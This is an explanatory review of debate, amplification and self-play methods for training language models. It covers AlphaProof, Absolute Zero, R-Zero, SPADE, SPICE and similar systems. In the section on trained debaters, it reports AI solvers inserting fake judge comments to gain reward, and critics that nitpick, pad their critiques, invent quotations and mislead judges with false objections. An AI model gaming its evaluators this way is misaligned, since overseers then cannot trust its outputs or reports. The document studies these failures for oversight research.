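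In the proposal's example, two debaters argue about where to go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know every fact about both places, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever would change the decision. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

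Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. A beginner can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but if two copies play their best moves from there to the end of the game, the beginner can count the points and see who won. A single game between strong players is therefore evidence about a tree of possible moves too large for anyone to examine.

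The mathematical version replaces the human with a fast program H that answers yes or no. In a debate of two statements, one debater chooses *x* to get a yes and the other chooses *y* to get a no. With perfect debaters, the result is yes exactly when

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, H(question, x, y) = yes.

Winning positions in the stone game have the same structure. A player with four stones can win by taking one, because every reply then loses. Irving and colleagues prove that with enough rounds and perfect debaters, a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, for example as its square or cube. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

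For example, suppose a debater claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers up to one million, when the true count is 78,498. The debater must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If the two counts add up to 78,500, at least one is wrong, and the opponent points to a wrong one. The debaters then split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

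But the honest debater must be able to find the wrong half. The original theory assumed that an honest debater could simulate a number of steps that grows exponentially with the problem's size, according to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). The paper introduces new forms of debate in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many.

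Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network that saw only the few pixels the debaters chose to reveal. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel's color, but a debater using language can invent facts.

The researchers list other ways that debate could fail. People may reject a true argument because it contradicts what they already believe. The debaters could also cycle between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. They might both learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then find that lying works again. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes a further difficulty from earlier experiments with people. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long and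 complicated that the honest one has no short reply. The lie is then easier to tell than to refute, contrary to the central claim.

### AlphaGo Zero as amplification

Christiano had already drawn a different lesson from AlphaGo Zero in a 2017 blog post, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. He saw its training loop as repeated amplification, in which search turns a weak policy into a stronger but slower one and the network then learns to imitate the stronger one.

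*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) applies this structure to questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Suppose a patient asks which of two medicines to take. A person could split this into questions about side effects, other prescriptions and the patient's medical history, let copies of a model answer each one, and combine the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer in a single step, which prepares it to help with harder questions in the next round.

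Amplification doesn't need an opponent, and MuZero used the same kind of loop in single-player Atari games. But amplification needs a reliable way to improve on the current model. AlphaGo Zero got this from exact rules and game results. When people split up a question, the improvement depends on how well they choose the parts and combine the answers, and a mistake can pass into the next round with no final score to reveal it. Debate uses the same kind of tree of smaller questions, but the debaters follow only the branch they disagree on.

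### What trained debaters have achieved

The newest experiment provides qualified support for debate. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model to play both sides of a game about mathematics problems, writing a solution as the solver and arguing against it as the critic. A weaker Gemini model, which did not learn during the experiment, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six of the eight votes favored the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run with an answer checker.

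| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads the critique | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer checker. More importantly, it kept accuracy near its peak later in training. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Preventing this decline would be valuable for tasks without an answer key, because developers couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

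The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early tests without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned to object to trivial details, because it received more reward when the judge voted against the solver. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critique recovered much of the performance lost by weakening the judge.

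In another test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic according to the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well but was slow to learn to convince the judge, so the judge was probably part of what held debate back. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) find in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections. They think the results differed partly because the problems in that experiment were too easy for the model.

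People may judge debates better than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference for debates in which two models each had to defend an assigned statement for three rounds and could not concede. Irving and colleagues had let debaters choose their side, so that training would not reward them for defending a statement they knew to be false.

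## What has self-play achieved where a program can check a language model's answers?

When a program can check a language model's answers, the model doesn't need to convince a judge. But without an opponent of equal strength, it needs a person or a model to give it problems of the right difficulty.

### AlphaProof: searching for proofs

DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs for the proof checker Lean, comes closest to AlphaZero's design. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a pretrained language model combined with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. The company announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

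A position in this game is a list of goals, each with a statement to prove and the assumptions available for proving it. A move is a tactic, a short instruction that changes a goal. Suppose the goal is to prove that every natural number is even or odd. The tactic "intro n" picks an arbitrary number *n*, and the new goal is to show that *n* is even or odd. An induction tactic then splits this goal in two. The first is to prove the claim for 0, and the second is to prove it for *n* + 1, assuming it holds for *n*. Lean computes the new goals exactly and returns an error if a tactic doesn't apply. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

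Lean thus provides both the rules and the win signal, but a prover can't list every legal move as a Go program can, because a tactic can be almost any piece of text. AlphaProof's network therefore suggests candidates, and the search keeps those that Lean accepts. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, built a small open prover on the same principles and met problems that don't arise in Go. In one run, the network suggested the same tactic more than once at 32% of the positions, which left the search with fewer moves to try. In addition, 18% of the valid tactics led back to a goal that the proof had already passed through, so the program discarded them.

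The scoring is different too, because the prover has no opponent. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaProof loses a point for every step, so shorter proofs score higher. When a proof splits into subgoals, only the longest branch counts. If the branches take three and five steps, the proof scores −6 including the split itself, not −9. The network's value estimates this score, and therefore how much work remains. Since every branch must be proved, the search turns first to the subgoal that looks hardest.

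A prover can't start from random moves as AlphaZero did, because a random string of characters is almost never a valid tactic. Kripner and Straka say this is why they trained their prover on human material first. AlphaProof's network also began with code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate the steps of human proofs in Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics, before reinforcement learning started.

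The practice problems also came from people. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, a version of Gemini translated about a million problems, from school exercises to Olympiad questions, into about 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were wrong, but they were still precise statements that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. A scheduling program favored statements that AlphaProof had not solved or had solved only sometimes, and it allowed longer searches after repeated failures. Each proof that Lean accepted became training data.

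### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of them for 21 points, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score was 28 of 42 points. A gold medal required 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

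DeepMind's systems reached a silver-medal score but exceeded the contest's time limits. Students work on the problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for others.

AlphaProof also kept training during the contest, on variants of the problems it was trying to solve. A variant might drop a condition, generalize the claim or replace one mathematical structure with another. One variant of a claim about all positive integers could cover only the even ones. Solving the easier variants gave the network proofs to learn from, even while every attempt at the original problem failed.

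### How much of AlphaProof is self-play?

AlphaProof's main training run was reinforcement learning with search, much like MuZero's training on single-player Atari games. AlphaProof generated its own attempts, but the problems were translations of ones that people had posed. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) classifies AlphaProof as self-play with a pretrained language model, but that description fits only part of the system.

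Training on variants is closer to self-play because the system generates its own problems, although each set of variants starts from a problem that a person wrote. DeepMind's announcement compares AlphaProof with the human contestants but not with a version trained without variants, so it doesn't show how much the variants contributed.

Systems that don't use AlphaProof's form of search have also reached such results. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that a year later, Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each reached the gold-medal level by solving five of the six problems with proofs written in ordinary language. In formal mathematics, Kripner and Straka report that Seed-Prover, built on a large language model, solves 99.6% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection of Olympiad and undergraduate problems. Their own prover solves 50.8% with 16 attempts per problem,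 using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing. They leave open whether search with small models could match large language models given the same amount of computing.

### Absolute Zero: a model that writes its own exercises

In proposer-solver training, a model also writes the problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model for both roles and Python to check the answers. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees two of these and has to work out the third.

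- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program.

The training run began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues note that the model could have started without it. "Zero" refers only to the absence of human-written tasks, and the model had already learned from human text and code in pretraining.

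Suppose the proposer has seen a few earlier tasks and writes a program that removes duplicates from a list, squares the remaining numbers and adds them up. The proposer also supplies the input [3, 1, 3, 2]. Python checks that the program runs, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output twice. The output, 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, then becomes the correct answer.

The solver then receives the program and the list and makes, say, eight attempts to predict the output. Six attempts give 14. The other two forget to remove the second 3 and give 23. Each correct attempt earns 1 and each wrong one −0.5. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate *s*:

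reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

Here *s* is 0.75, so the proposer earns 0.25. Training then adjusts the shared weights to make the correct predictions and the better-rewarded proposals more likely. Each reward is compared with the average for the same role and type of task, so that a role isn't penalized because its rewards are generally low.

The same program can also test abduction, where the solver has to find an input that produces 14. The checker accepts [1, 2, 3] even if the proposer used a different list, because it runs the program instead of comparing inputs. For induction, the solver sees only half of the examples, so a program that just stores those answers will fail on the other half.

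The reward formula favors the hardest tasks that the solver can still solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring tasks of moderate difficulty. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts gives the proposer a reward of 0.875, while one it gets right four times gives 0.5. If all eight attempts fail, the reward is zero.

After training, the version based on Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 50.4 on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks. The best rival trained on human-written problems averaged 48.6, but it had started from a different model. Results are more mixed when the models compared have the same starting point.

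| Starting model | Before training | Absolute Zero | Best rival with human-written problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Absolute Zero's tasks were clearly better only for the programming model. The competing models also used different problems and training methods, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the tasks. Gains grew with the size of the programming model, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues report that the Llama version occasionally wrote concerning passages in its reasoning, and call for work on safer training.

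### Replacing tests with proofs

Absolute Zero's answers are easy to check because the proposer supplies a program that produces them. Most programming tasks start from a description instead, and tests leave the gaps described earlier. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces tests with formal verification. Its proposer writes a specification, a precise statement of which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output. The solver writes a program in Rust, along with any proof steps needed, and a tool called Verus checks that the program meets the specification for every allowed input.

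In the earlier example of finding the largest number in a list, a specification could require that the result be in the list and that no number in the list exceed it. Verus would then reject the function that returns the last number, even if it passed all three tests. But the specification itself can be wrong. If it didn't require the result to be in the list, Verus could accept a function that returns a number larger than any in the list.

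Verus accepts only programs that meet the specification, but it sometimes rejects a correct one because it can't complete the proof. Wilf and colleagues therefore train the solver only on accepted solutions and don't penalize it for rejected ones.

The solver was a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. It started with 274 specifications, translated from human-written problems, and never trained on human solutions. The solver attempted each problem ten times, and the researchers labeled the problem easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's success rate. The proposer received 12 labeled examples and a request for a new problem of a given difficulty. The examples changed as the solver improved, while the proposer's weights stayed fixed.

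The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded. The first column covers the 274 starting problems, which the solver practiced on. The other two cover new problems from MBPP and HumanEval, programming benchmarks that other researchers had adapted for Verus.

| Version | Starting problems | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus, an earlier system, without further training | 24.1% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
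| Trained on the starting problems only | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Without checking solutions | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Without difficulty labels | 60.2% | 23.0% | 13.8% |
| With the same examples in every request | 55.0% | 20.3% | 14.3% |

Training on the starting problems alone is a fair baseline because it uses the same model, human material and learning method. Compared with this baseline, adding the generated problems more than doubled the success rate on MBPP. But without verification, when the solver trained on all its attempts, right or wrong, it did no better overall than the baseline.

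Changing the examples helped more than the difficulty labels did, since it led to about two and a half times as many distinct problems. The labels may have helped less because the proposer couldn't follow them well. The solver's average success rate was 55% on problems meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard.

Wilf and colleagues also started the loop from the MBPP specifications, again without solutions, and the success rate on MBPP rose to 36.8%. As with AlphaProof's variants, practice on problems similar to the target worked better than general practice.

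### Breaking programs and playing games

Software repair offers another way to create tasks. In *Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one role puts bugs into a working project and the other tries to fix them, with tests as the checker. A correct repair always exists, because the project worked before. But tests can again miss errors, and the method has to rely on them because verification like that of Verus is rarely available for a large project.

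*SPIRAL* (2025) returns to play against an opponent. It trains a language model against itself on multi-turn, zero-sum text games, so the rules determine who wins and the opponent provides the difficulty. The aim is to improve the model's reasoning outside the games rather than to produce a strong player. A later project from the same line of research tested this kind of transfer with games that the model invents.

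### SPADE: writing the game as well

In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes whole environments. Each is a Python program with one function that starts an episode and another that takes an action and returns a reward and what happens next. In a simple word game, for example, the program picks a secret five-letter word, gives the player six guesses, and shows which letters are right after each one. The proposer therefore writes the equivalents of AlphaZero's game rules and win signal.

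The proposer also writes a hint that helps the player without giving away the answer. The same model then plays the game with and without the hint, and the difference between its average scores makes up 40% of the proposer's final reward. In one game from the paper, the average rose from 0.30 without the hint to 0.65 with it. If the model does equally well without the hint, it has probably mastered the game already, and if it fails even with the hint, the game may be impossible. The other 60% of the reward favors games that the model wins between 40% and 60% of the time.

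SPADE checks only that a game's code is valid and runs, so a game could reject a correct answer or reward a wrong one. The results on outside benchmarks suggest that enough of the games scored answers correctly for training to help.

During self-play, the proposer also draws on human text, basing its games on passages from 15,000 mathematics and science documents. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models this way and compared their average scores on eight benchmarks with those of models trained on fixed collections of environments.

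| Qwen3 model | Before training | Fixed collection written by the same model | Fixed collection designed by people | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

The 400 environments designed by people are a demanding baseline because they adjust their difficulty to the learner. SPADE outscored this baseline by 1.6 points with the smallest model and 5.3 with the largest. All the versions trained for 400 iterations, but SPADE used additional compute to write games and play them with hints.

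Without the documents, the 30-billion-parameter model improved by 3.3 points instead of 8.1, reaching 53.5. It scored a similar 53.0 with games that the stronger model GPT-5.5 had written in advance using such documents. SPADE therefore did best when it combined human text with a proposer that kept learning.

### Explorer-Zero: setting tasks by doing them first

A proposer can also set tasks in an environment that people have already built, but it is hard to know which tasks are possible there. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having the proposer carry out each task before setting it.

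Suppose the environment is a simulated house. The proposer looks around and finds an apple, then picks it up, washes it and puts it in the fridge. It saves the state of the house after picking up the apple and again after washing it as checkpoints, and saves the final state as the goal. The solver starts in the original house and receives only a description of the task. A program compares the states the solver reaches with the saved ones, so no judge is needed.

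A solver that finishes the task earns 1, and one that fails earns the share of checkpoints it reached. Picking up the apple without washing it earns 0.5. This matters because the training method learns only from differences between attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and only complete success counts, the chance that all *G* attempts get the same reward is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

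With a success rate of 5%, the chance that all eight attempts fail is about 66%, so the solver would learn nothing from about two-thirds of the tasks. Checkpoints distinguish better failures from worse ones, but they can also reward some failures too much. Under the paper's formula, a solver that picks up and washes the apple but leaves it in the sink earns the full reward, because it reached both checkpoints.

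The proposer receives a difficulty reward of 1 − |2s − 1|, where *s* is again the solver's success rate, plus smaller bonuses for checkpoints and varied actions. Unlike Absolute Zero's reward, the difficulty reward is highest for tasks that the solver completes half the time. A task that the solver completes in one of eight attempts gives a difficulty reward of only 0.25.

The researchers tested the method in ALFWorld, a household simulated in text; ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments; and AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for tasks such as managing payments and to-do lists. They used models with 4 billion parameters for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and models with 30 billion for the AppWorld results below.

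| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| Best earlier self-play method tested | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

Human-written tasks gave better results than self-play alone, though by only three points in AppWorld. Using both worked best, but the combined runs included 200 additional training steps, which may explain some of the gain. In AppWorld, a proposer that wrote tasks without exploring reached 29.5%. Exploration raised this to 45.8%, and checkpoints raised it to 59.7%.

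The method needs no human-written tasks, but people built the environments and decided which changes count when the program compares two states. In ALFWorld, for instance, the program treats all apples as interchangeable.

### How far the gains reach

Absolute Zero trained the programming model only on Python tasks, yet the model's average score in mathematics rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Training the same model on human-written programming problems raised the average to at most 28.5. This is strong evidence of transfer, but the starting score was unusually low. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the general Qwen2.5-7B model scored 37.0 without Absolute Zero. Much of the gain may therefore come from mathematics the model had learned in pretraining but didn't yet use well.

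Some of SPADE's benchmarks resemble its games more closely than others. Four are sets of puzzles on algorithms, logic and similar skills. The others are two years of an American mathematics competition, a set of difficult science questions and a programming benchmark. The following results are the 30-billion-parameter model's average scores for each group.

| Training | Puzzles | Mathematics, science and programming |
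|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 62.2 |
| Fixed collection written by the same model | 40.4 | 62.4 |
| Fixed collection designed by people | 46.3 | 59.8 |
| SPADE | 51.5 | 65.1 |

SPADE gained about 13 points on the puzzles and 3 on the other benchmarks. Most of the gain on the other benchmarks came from science (5.4 points) and programming (4.1), while the two mathematics scores rose by about one point each. Practice on games thus improved reasoning elsewhere, but much less than on similar puzzles. Training on the environments designed by people lowered the average on the other benchmarks, so this transfer isn't automatic.

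Liu, Yu and colleagues found the same pattern when SPADE wrote environments for practicing with software tools. The largest model gained 13.9 points on the benchmark most like those environments, and 5.7 and 3.6 points on two others.

Explorer-Zero tested its agents in the same environments where they had practiced, so the results don't show whether practice in a simulated house would help with apps. In AppWorld, the checkpoints made little difference on simple tasks and helped most on complex ones, including tasks that required several apps.

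## Why do self-play loops in language models stall?

Self-play between a proposer and a solver usually helps a language model at first, but after a few rounds the improvement often stops or reverses. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes the same pattern of early success and later collapse in models that compute their own rewards.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recorded such a decline in detail. Its proposer and solver start as copies of one pretrained model and then learn separately. The proposer writes mathematics problems, and the solver answers each one ten times. No program works out the correct answers, so the solver's most common answer becomes the label, which training treats as correct.

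The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where *p* is the share of the solver's answers that match the label. Explorer-Zero's difficulty reward uses the same curve, but here *p* measures agreement instead of success. A penalty lowers the reward for problems worded much like others in the same batch. The proposer then writes 8,000 problems, and the solver completes the iteration by training on those where three to seven of its ten answers match the label.

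The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, over four iterations. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks. To estimate how many labels were right, the researchers had two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini, answer samples of the problems.

| Iteration | Mathematics score | Labels right, by GPT-4o's answers | Labels right, by Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
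| 0 | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42% |

The model also improved on general reasoning, although it had practiced only mathematics. This gain is 7.5 points in the paper's abstract but 4.8 in its table.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) ran R-Zero for five iterations, and by the end the mathematics score had dropped to 42.9, about where it started. Larger models' scores start to decline later. A version with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first iteration.

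### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the proposer asks for the average speed of a car that drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. The answer is 40 km/h, because the car spends twice as long on the slow leg. Many people average the two speeds and say 45. If the solver answers 45 six times, 40 three times and 50 once, the most common answer, 45, becomes the label. The proposer gets a reward of 0.8 for a problem of suitable difficulty. The solver gets 1 for each answer of 45 and 0 for each correct answer, so training makes the mistake more common.

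Voting can still help overall. Suppose that on every problem, 60% of the attempts give the most common answer, and that when this answer is wrong, 30% give the correct one. If training continues until the solver always gives its original majority answer, its accuracy changes as follows.

| Problems on which the majority is right | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
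| 70% | 51% | 70% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 30% | 39% | 30% |

Training on majority-vote labels helps even when half of them are wrong, because the solver seldom solved the mislabeled problems anyway. But accuracy can't rise above the share of problems the majority got right at the start, and the original model could have reached that level by voting, without training. If the proposer moves on to problems the majority usually gets wrong, training makes the solver worse.

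This calculation treats each problem separately, but all the answers come from the same weights. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) argues that training on one problem also changes the answers to others, which can make the whole model collapse. It cites earlier work in which training on up to 128 problems was stable, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking, where the model earned more reward without getting better at the task. At the extreme, a model that answered "2" to every problem would always agree with itself and receive the full reward. R-Zero's filter would discard those problems because the answers are unanimous, but it can't detect a mistake that the solver makes six times out of ten.

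Huang, Yu and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline. The smallest model began to get worse when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were. The models therefore don't share a single accuracy threshold, but wrong labels could still harm a small model more than a larger one. Another experiment suggests that wrong labels do matter. When a single model played both roles, its labels were less accurate in the first iteration (63% right, against 71%), and its score began to fall after that iteration. The researchers suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

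### When the proposer repeats itself

Exact checkers don't prevent the proposer from writing useless tasks. According to Liu, Qi and colleagues, Absolute Zero's proposer tended to drift toward programs that return their input. Python can check such a task perfectly, but the solver learns nothing from it.

Repetition is harder to notice. One problem might be to find how many chickens and rabbits have 10 heads and 28 legs in total, and another to find how many motorcycles and cars are in a group of 10 vehicles with 28 wheels. R-Zero's repetition penalty treats these problems as different because they share few words, but they have the same equations and the same solution, six and four. The penalty also compares problems only within a batch, so the proposer can repeat problems from earlier batches without being penalized.

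Li, He and colleagues measured this repetition by asking GPT-4o whether each new problem was equivalent to one of the three most similar earlier ones. Under R-Zero, the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84%, even though the repetition penalty, which the designers had chosen to measure repetition, fell.

R-Diverse keeps a memory of earlier problems and penalizes new ones that resemble them. To compare problems by method instead of wording, it has a coding model translate each one into a short program. It also mixes some old problems into the solver's training. With these changes, the mathematics score rose in all five iterations, reaching 52.6, and the share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%. Without the memory, the score was 49.6, and without comparing programs, it was 50.5.

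R-Diverse improved steadily over five iterations while still taking its labels from majority votes. This is good evidence that repetition caused much of R-Zero's decline, although five iterations are too few to show how long the improvement would last.

### When there is little left to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues look for a common cause behind these failures. They add a third role, the verifier, which gives feedback on solutions. In R-Zero, that feedback comes from the solver's own vote. When one model plays all three roles, it turns the knowledge in its weights into questions, solutions and judgments. This can't add information in Shannon's sense, but it can make existing structure easier to learn. They argue that the loop keeps improving only if each iteration's data contains more learnable information for the current model than the previous iteration's data did. They measure learnable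 information by epiplexity, the structure that a learner with limited computing can extract.

Their experiments use Absolute Zero's three types of task. In the first experiment, three models wrote tasks, and solvers with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters learned from them. Tasks by stronger proposers contained more learnable information. Induction tasks, where the solver writes a program from examples, contained much more than tasks where it predicts inputs or outputs. Larger solvers extracted more information up to a point, then less, which the researchers attribute to memorization.

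In the second experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model by self-play for nine iterations.

| Task | Solver's reward, iterations 1 and 9 | Learnable information in iterations 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | −0.30, −0.15 | 76, 459, 77, 462, 474 |
| Abduction | 0.15, 0.94 | 49, 49, 50, 181, 49 |
| Deduction | −0.04, 0.32 | 146, 149, 45, 152, 160 |

The solver's reward rose for every type of task, while the learnable information went up and down. The problem is clearest in abduction, where the reward was 0.94. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −0.5, as in the original method, the solver was right about 96% of the time. It had little left to learn from these tasks, and the proposer had failed to find harder ones.

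The epiplexity figures are less convincing. For each type of task, they jump between a low and a high level, with few values in between. The method trains a network on the tasks for several passes and takes its estimate from the pass with the best total description length, so a small change in the data could switch the pass and change the estimate sharply. The experiment also covers a single run of one small model. Liu, Qi and colleagues call their experiments diagnostic, and note that learnable information isn't necessarily useful for the task.

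### Three proposed remedies

Their first remedy is to ensure that problems stay easier to propose and check than to solve. For example, a proposer can multiply 83 by 97 and ask for the prime factors of 8,051. The proposer has the answer without a vote, while the solver has to search for it. The difficulty must suit the solver. If it had to factor the product of two 100-digit primes, every attempt would fail and it would learn nothing. As the solver improves, the proposer and the verifier must improve with it. One way to do this is to turn the solver's best solutions into new problems.

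The second remedy is to increase the model's capacity, either by adding parameters or by allowing longer reasoning. Otherwise, a limit on answer length would make the solver fail at long tasks it could learn to do. The third remedy is to bring in outside information. Ideally, the proposer would look up material related to the solver's recent failures and write tasks about it.

The first remedy can leave the loop self-contained, apart from any exact checker that people supply. Adding parameters brings in no outside data if developers enlarge the existing model instead of replacing it with a bigger pretrained one. The third remedy deliberately opens the loop. Liu, Qi and colleagues consider this necessary because a closed loop contains only finite information. They don't test any of the three remedies in a full training run.

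*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* gives a reason to doubt that a loop needs outside data. In its loop, a proposer writes programs, and a network that starts from random weights learns to predict their output. The proposer gets a higher reward for programs that push the network further in the direction it has recently been learning. The network's predictions of natural data, which it never trained on, improve steadily as compute increases.

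AlphaZero is a stronger counterexample. It used no outside games and kept its network the same size throughout a run, so it followed neither the second remedy nor the third. It did have an extreme form of the first. The rules scored games between strong players as exactly as games between beginners, whereas R-Zero's labels became less accurate as its problems got harder.

AlphaZero's opponent also improved automatically. Results are most informative when either side could win. If a player wins with probability *s*, the variance of the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.05 at 95%. Two copies of one network stay near 50%, while R-Zero's proposer has to learn to keep problems at the right level. An opponent also discourages some kinds of repetition, because it can exploit a weak move that a player keeps making. This protection is incomplete,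 as KataGo's trouble with rings showed, but a solver has no way to penalize a proposer for a dull question.

### SPICE: questions from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a method developed at Meta, draws outside information from 20,000 documents. One model plays both proposer and solver. As proposer, it reads a passage and writes a question and answer based on it. As solver, it has to answer the question without seeing the passage. This design addresses two weaknesses that the researchers see in closed loops: factual errors accumulate, and the proposer knows nothing that the solver doesn't.

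One passage gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question whose answer, the Moon's diameter, is in the passage. Later it generated a question about a fictional planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The solver had to work out the distance to the star from the ratio of diameter to distance.

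The table shows average scores on eleven benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 43.0 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 |
| Questions from a fixed model with 32 billion parameters | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 |

In a separate comparison on the smaller model, SPICE reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them, so the documents account for about three of the eight points gained. They supply both new subject matter and more reliable answers, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The subject matter does seem to contribute, since mathematical documents alone gave the best mathematics scores and general documents alone the best general reasoning scores.

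In SPICE, a program can compare the solver's answer with one supported by a document. This check doesn't work for requests such as advice or a short story, so self-play on them needs another replacement for the win signal.

### G-Zero: learning from hints

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, avoid learned judges because a model can exploit a judge's preferences and can't improve beyond what the judge recognizes. Their proposer writes a request and a short hint. The solver answers without the hint, and the method then measures how much less likely that answer becomes once the model sees the hint:

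δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token without the hint) − log P(token with the hint)].

Suppose the request is for an email declining a wedding invitation, and the hint is to mention a shared memory. If the tokens of the original email have a typical probability of 0.50 without the hint and 0.40 with it, δ is log(0.50/0.40), or about 0.22. The proposer's reward rises with δ and is reduced for long hints and repeated requests. The solver then writes a second answer using the hint, and training makes it prefer this version to the original.

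This procedure doesn't check that the second answer is better. A hint to list every reason for staying away could change the email just as much and make it worse. The researchers prove that the method can approach the best possible policy in a simplified setting, but the proof requires that the hinted answers usually are better. In practice, they discard the half of the pairs with the largest δ, partly because the hints in those pairs may give away the answer.

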